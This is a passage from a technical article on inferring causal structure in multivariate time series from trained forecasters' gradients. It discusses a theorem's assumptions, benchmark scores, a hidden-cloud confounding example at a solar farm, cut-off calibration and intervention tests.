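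The formula uses the whole density because a cause can change the spread of a quantity without changing its average. Suppose y is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation x, and x is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2. The best forecast of y is always zero, so its gradient is zero, but H is 1. If the noise is normal with the same variance everywhere, H is the mean squared gradient of the best forecast divided by the noise variance. For the water and the room in the heating system, H is 0.5² / 1 = 0.25.

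The theorem needs five assumptions.

- Once the direct causes of y are known, the hidden influences on y must be unrelated to every other reading in the window. This holds if there are no hidden influences. It can also hold if there are some, as long as they don't make y move with readings that aren't among its causes.
- No series may influence another within the same time step. With hourly readings, an effect that takes a minute breaks this rule.
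- The window must reach back far enough to include every direct cause. If it doesn't, readings that carry information about a missing cause can take its place.
- Effects must not cancel exactly, a condition called faithfulness. Suppose cold weather turns up the heating just enough to keep a room steady, and nobody records the heating. The outdoor temperature then says nothing about the room temperature, although it is one of its causes.
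- The densities must be regular. Every combination of readings within some range must be possible, which rules out on/off valves and inputs tied by an exact relation. The log density must also vary without jumps. If a pump starts when a level passes a mark, the gradient is zero on both sides of the mark and H misses the edge.

Wang and colleagues consider exact cancellation practically impossible because any small change in the strength of an effect would end it. This is reasonable for most natural systems, but a thermostat is designed to cancel the effect of the weather and adjusts when the cancellation fails. The faithfulness assumption is therefore more doubtful in a controlled plant.

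The proof has four steps:

1. By the first assumption, the density of y given the whole window depends only on the direct causes of y. Other readings add nothing once those causes are known.
2. H is an average of squares, so it is zero only if the derivative is zero practically everywhere. Integrating a zero derivative shows that the log density doesn't change with x, so x adds no information about y once all the other readings are known. The converse also holds.
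3. If x isn't a direct cause, it adds no information by step 1, so H is zero by step 2.
4. If x is a direct cause, faithfulness means that it does add information once the other readings are known, so H is above zero.

Step 2 is a purely mathematical result: H tests for Granger causality in the whole distribution. The link to causation comes only from the assumptions in the other steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that White and Lu showed in 2010 that Granger causality and direct causation almost always coincide under a similar condition on hidden influences. The 2026 theorem adds the assumption of faithfulness, under which the two always coincide, and gives a quantity that one can compute from a trained model.

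### Does it have to be a transformer?

The proof concerns the true density of the data, so it applies to any model that fits this density well, not only a transformer, as Wang and colleagues note. In their own tests, a small convolutional network did about as well as a deep transformer in many settings. On CausalTime, a benchmark of realistic series for air quality, traffic and medicine, a plain two-layer network scored higher than their transformer on air quality (an AUC of 0.913 against 0.866) and medicine (0.872 against 0.724), but lower on traffic (0.635 against 0.703). The penalised network of Zhou and colleagues scored higher than the transformer on all three.

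A network that fits well must match the slopes as well as the values. If a network added the wobbly function's sine term, 0.01 sin(1000x), for an irrelevant reading x, its forecasts would barely change. But that reading would have a mean squared gradient of 50, compared with 1 for a real cause with a slope of 1. An edge should therefore also have to pass a finite-step test on a sample of windows.

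### From relevance scores to a graph

In practice, Wang and colleagues make two approximations. They train the transformer on squared error, so it learns the average of y but not its spread and can miss causes that affect only the spread. And they replace the mean squared gradient with the average absolute score from layer-wise relevance propagation, in a version that multiplies each reading by a modified gradient. The full procedure is:

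1. Standardise each series and train the transformer to forecast the next value of every series from a window of past readings.
2. For each target, compute the relevance of every past reading in many windows, and average the absolute values.
3. Keep the k readings with the highest averages as the target's direct causes.

Multiplying the gradient by the reading can change the ranking. Suppose a standardised reading u has a slope of 0.5 everywhere, while another, v, has a slope of 10 between −0.1 and 0.1 and a slope of zero elsewhere. The mean squared gradient is about 8 for v and 0.25 for u. Gradient times input reverses the order, with averages of 0.04 for v and 0.4 for u, because v's slope is nonzero only where v itself is close to zero. Since the method keeps a fixed number of readings, a change in ranking can change the graph.

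Each series in the simulated systems had about three direct causes on average. The table compares the transformer's F1 score with that of the best other method in each test. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a score of 1 means the inferred graph matches the true one exactly.

| Simulated system | Transformer | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 series, linear | 0.95 | 0.98 |
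| 100 series, linear | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 100 series, nonlinear | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 10 series, linear, delays of up to 50 steps | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 10 series, nonlinear, noise mixed in nonlinearly | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Two periods with different graphs, a million steps | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Ten periods with different graphs, a million steps | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The transformer is clearly better for large nonlinear systems and long delays. For ordinary linear systems, older, simpler methods work just as well. The transformer also needs a lot of data. At one reading a minute, collecting a million steps takes almost two years. A plant that changes its operating mode every few months would be similar to the case in the last row, where about three quarters of the edges were wrong.

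Wang and colleagues also tried Chronos-2, a forecaster pretrained on many kinds of series. It forecast three new linear datasets well, but the graphs from its gradients were poor until they trained it further on each dataset.

### What happened with hidden variables?

In another test, Wang and colleagues left 3, 5 or 10 variables out of the data, and the F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.60. They attribute the fall to false edges that the transformer learned because of the hidden variables. The published error counts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the method always drew 30 edges, three for each of ten series, although hiding more variables left fewer true edges between the measured series.

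| Hidden variables | True edges, average | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 22.7 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The method found every true edge in all four cases. With 13.3 true edges and 30 drawn, precision can't exceed 0.44, so even a method that ranked every true edge first would have got the same scores. DYNOTEARS, an older method that chooses the number of edges itself, drew no false edges on the same data and had F1 scores between 0.93 and 0.95.

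The test therefore shows how much fixing k in advance worsens the results, but it provides little evidence about hidden common causes. These can cause much larger errors than the table suggests, even in a system with only two sensors.

### A cloud that no sensor records

Clouds drift across a solar farm, passing light sensor A first and light sensor B a minute later. Let z(t) be the dimming caused by the cloud that reaches the edge of the farm in minute t, measured as a departure from the average. It has variance 1 and nobody can predict it from one minute to the next. The sensors record

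x(t) = z(t − 1) + noise of variance 1 (sensor A)

y(t) = z(t − 2) (sensor B)

and no instrument records z. The next reading of sensor B, y(t + 1), will be z(t − 1), which is also the cloud's part of sensor A's latest reading. Half the variance of x(t) comes from the cloud and half from noise, so the best forecast of y(t + 1) is 0.5x(t). Nothing earlier in either record improves it.

The forecast is useful because it halves the error variance from 1 to 0.5. Its gradient with respect to x(t) is 0.5, and H is 0.5² / 0.5 = 0.5, so A meets the theorem's criterion for a direct cause of B. But covering sensor A with a cloth changes the forecast for B without changing the light at B, so the effect of x on y is zero.

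More data can't correct the mistake. If the dimming and the noise are normally distributed, the two records have exactly the same statistics as records from a system in which A really does drive B:

y(t + 1) = 0.5x(t) + noise of variance 0.5

where x is unpredictable and has variance 2. The variances and all the correlations at every delay are equal, so no method that uses only these two records can tell the systems apart, however good its forecaster.

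The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because it breaks the theorem's first assumption. Sensor B has no measured causes, and the hidden influence on it is strongly correlated with A's previous reading. This is easy to miss, because z is independent over time, and Wang and colleagues say the assumption holds automatically if hidden influences are independent over time and there are no same-step effects. But their condition has to apply to everything hidden that acts on any series in a given minute. Here, the cloud that acts on A in one minute acts on B in the next, so the hidden influences in successive minutes are related. If the cloud reached both sensors in the same minute, A's past would carry no information about B's next reading, and the false edge would disappear.

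Recording z(t − 1) exactly would also remove the edge, because the gradient on x(t) would fall to zero. If the measurement has noise of variance 0.5, the best forecast still uses A's reading to average out the noise, and the gradient falls only to 0.25. Noise has the same effect when one series influences another through a third, so a noisy water sensor would give the boiler a direct edge to the room.

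Wang and colleagues suggest passing the transformer's graph to a second method designed for hidden variables, which made the graphs more accurate in their simulations. Such a method can use patterns among many series, but sensors A and B alone don't provide these patterns, so it could correctly report at most that a hidden common cause might explain the edge.

Local knowledge can also help. *Transforming Causality* (Huang, Yao and Divakaran, 2025) lets users delete edges they know to be false and then retrain a transformer that can't use them. (The printed formula sets the excluded attention scores to zero before the network converts them to weights, which would leave the weights above zero, so anyone copying it should check that the excluded weights are zero.) An engineer at the solar farm would know to delete the edge from A to B. The retrained forecaster would have the right graph but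 twice the error variance, so the farm should keep the original model for its forecasts.

### Finding an edge and measuring its strength

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem concerns only whether H is zero, and a larger H doesn't mean a stronger effect. With a slope of 0.5 and constant normal noise, H is 0.25 if the noise variance is 1 and 25 if it is 0.01. If edges to different targets were ranked by H, the edges to the most predictable targets would therefore come first.

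The mean squared gradient avoids this problem but drops the sign and depends on units. For y(t + 1) = x(t)² plus noise, its value is 4, even though a small increase in x has no average effect on y. To find the size of an effect, an engineer needs the signed slopes in physical units at the operating points of interest.

The penalty of Zhou and colleagues helps find edges, but it makes their estimated slopes too small. For a single input with variance 1 and a true slope of 0.5, the penalised forecaster learns a slope of 0.5 / (1 + λ), or 0.4 when λ is 0.25. A sensible approach is to choose the edges with the penalised model, then estimate their strengths by fitting a second, unpenalised model to only the chosen inputs. The second fit should use new data, because edges that looked strong by luck are more likely to have been chosen.

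### Thresholds, correlated sensors and limited data

A trained network almost never has a gradient of exactly zero, so every method needs a cut-off. Keeping the top k assigns k causes to every series, even one that has none. Wang and colleagues also tried keeping every reading with more than an equal share of the total relevance (2% for 50 candidates). Under this rule, at least one reading passes unless all the shares are equal. Precision fell as the windows got longer.

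Suryadi and colleagues train three networks and discard readings whose score is below 1% of the largest in each. They then go down each ranking and stop at the first reading that isn't on all three lists. This removes edges that depend on chance in training, but the 1% cutoff is again relative to the largest score. If a target has no causes, all its scores are noise, and many can pass the cutoff.

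None of these rules controls how often a false edge appears. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, a review from July 2026, makes the related point that leaving an input out of a fitted network is not in itself a calibrated test of non-causality, and neither are attention weights. The number of candidates makes this a practical problem. With 50 sensors and 200 time steps, there are 10,000 candidate readings for each target and 500,000 in total, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 5,000 false edges. Scoring whole sensors instead leaves 2,500 pairs and, at the same rate, about 25 false edges.

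One way to calibrate the cut-off is to shift a candidate series by several months, retrain the network and recompute the score. The shift preserves the series' own temporal pattern but breaks its connection to the target, so scores from many such shifts show how large a score can get by chance. If the data are seasonal, the shifts should be whole years. A useful second check is to compare held-out errors with and without the candidate, as in Granger's original test.

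Correlated sensors cause a different problem because equally accurate forecasters can have different gradients, as with the two proportional readings. *Forecasting Is Not Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about models that link advertising to sales. A penalty on the gradients selects among such models using a built-in preference rather than evidence, so the resulting graph can contradict the real one.

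Some evidence suggests that training can favour causes. Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026), in *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*, analysed a simplified transformer on data from a minimal causal chain. When the causes were strongly correlated, training filtered out misleading cues, and the model ended up using almost only the causes. This is encouraging for systems whose inputs include the causes, but it can't help at the solar farm, where the only cause is missing from the data.

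Wang and colleagues' transformer also tended to score the most recent readings higher than earlier ones, even when some of the true causes were older. They attribute this largely to the design of its attention mechanism. An edge at a delay of one step therefore needs evidence beyond its score.

### Testing an edge by changing something

Wang and colleagues call interventions the gold standard for causal claims, so they intervened on the trained transformer by raising each input by one standard deviation and measuring the average change in its forecasts. These changes were highly correlated with the relevance scores, which shows that the scores describe the model well. But the test changes only the model's inputs. At the solar farm, raising A's reading by one unit would change the forecast for B by exactly 0.5, matching the gradient, even though the edge is false.

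*Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, a more sceptical study from May 2026, tested whether forecasters' learned weights reveal causal structure. A state-space model had seemed to have an advantage when judged by interventions, but the advantage collapsed when the experimenters compared the model with a control of the same size and set variables to fixed values in the simulations. The remaining effect was larger with classical Granger causality, and a linear model matched or beat the state-space model. The study inferred structure from weights instead of gradients, so it doesn't refute the theorem, but it is a good reason to include a simple linear method in any comparison.

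Later work on gradients has made more modest claims. *Geometry-aware neural causal discovery for large-scale spatiotemporal systems* (August 2026) differentiates each location's forecast with respect to the other locations' readings and calls the result a "neural Granger sensitivity". It states that this sensitivity alone does not establish what an intervention would do or rule out hidden common causes.

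Tests of the gradient methods in this section mostly compare their graphs with simulators or prior knowledge, so a plant engineer still has to test important edges on the plant. For a small test, suppose someone dims sensor A by a random amount each minute, with variance 1 and independently of the clouds, and records B a minute later. After 100 minutes, the estimated effect of A on B has a standard error of about 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish an effect of 0.5 from zero. The recorded data could not have distinguished the two, no matter how many readings it contained.

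When such an experiment would be too expensive or dangerous, old logs may contain a substitute. A pump that stopped for scheduled maintenance, or a set point that changed at the start of each month, altered one quantity for a reason unrelated to the state of the process. If the downstream series responded after the expected delay each time, that is much stronger evidence for the edge than a gradient. Changes that an operator made in response to the process don't provide this evidence, because whatever prompted the operator could also have moved the downstream series.
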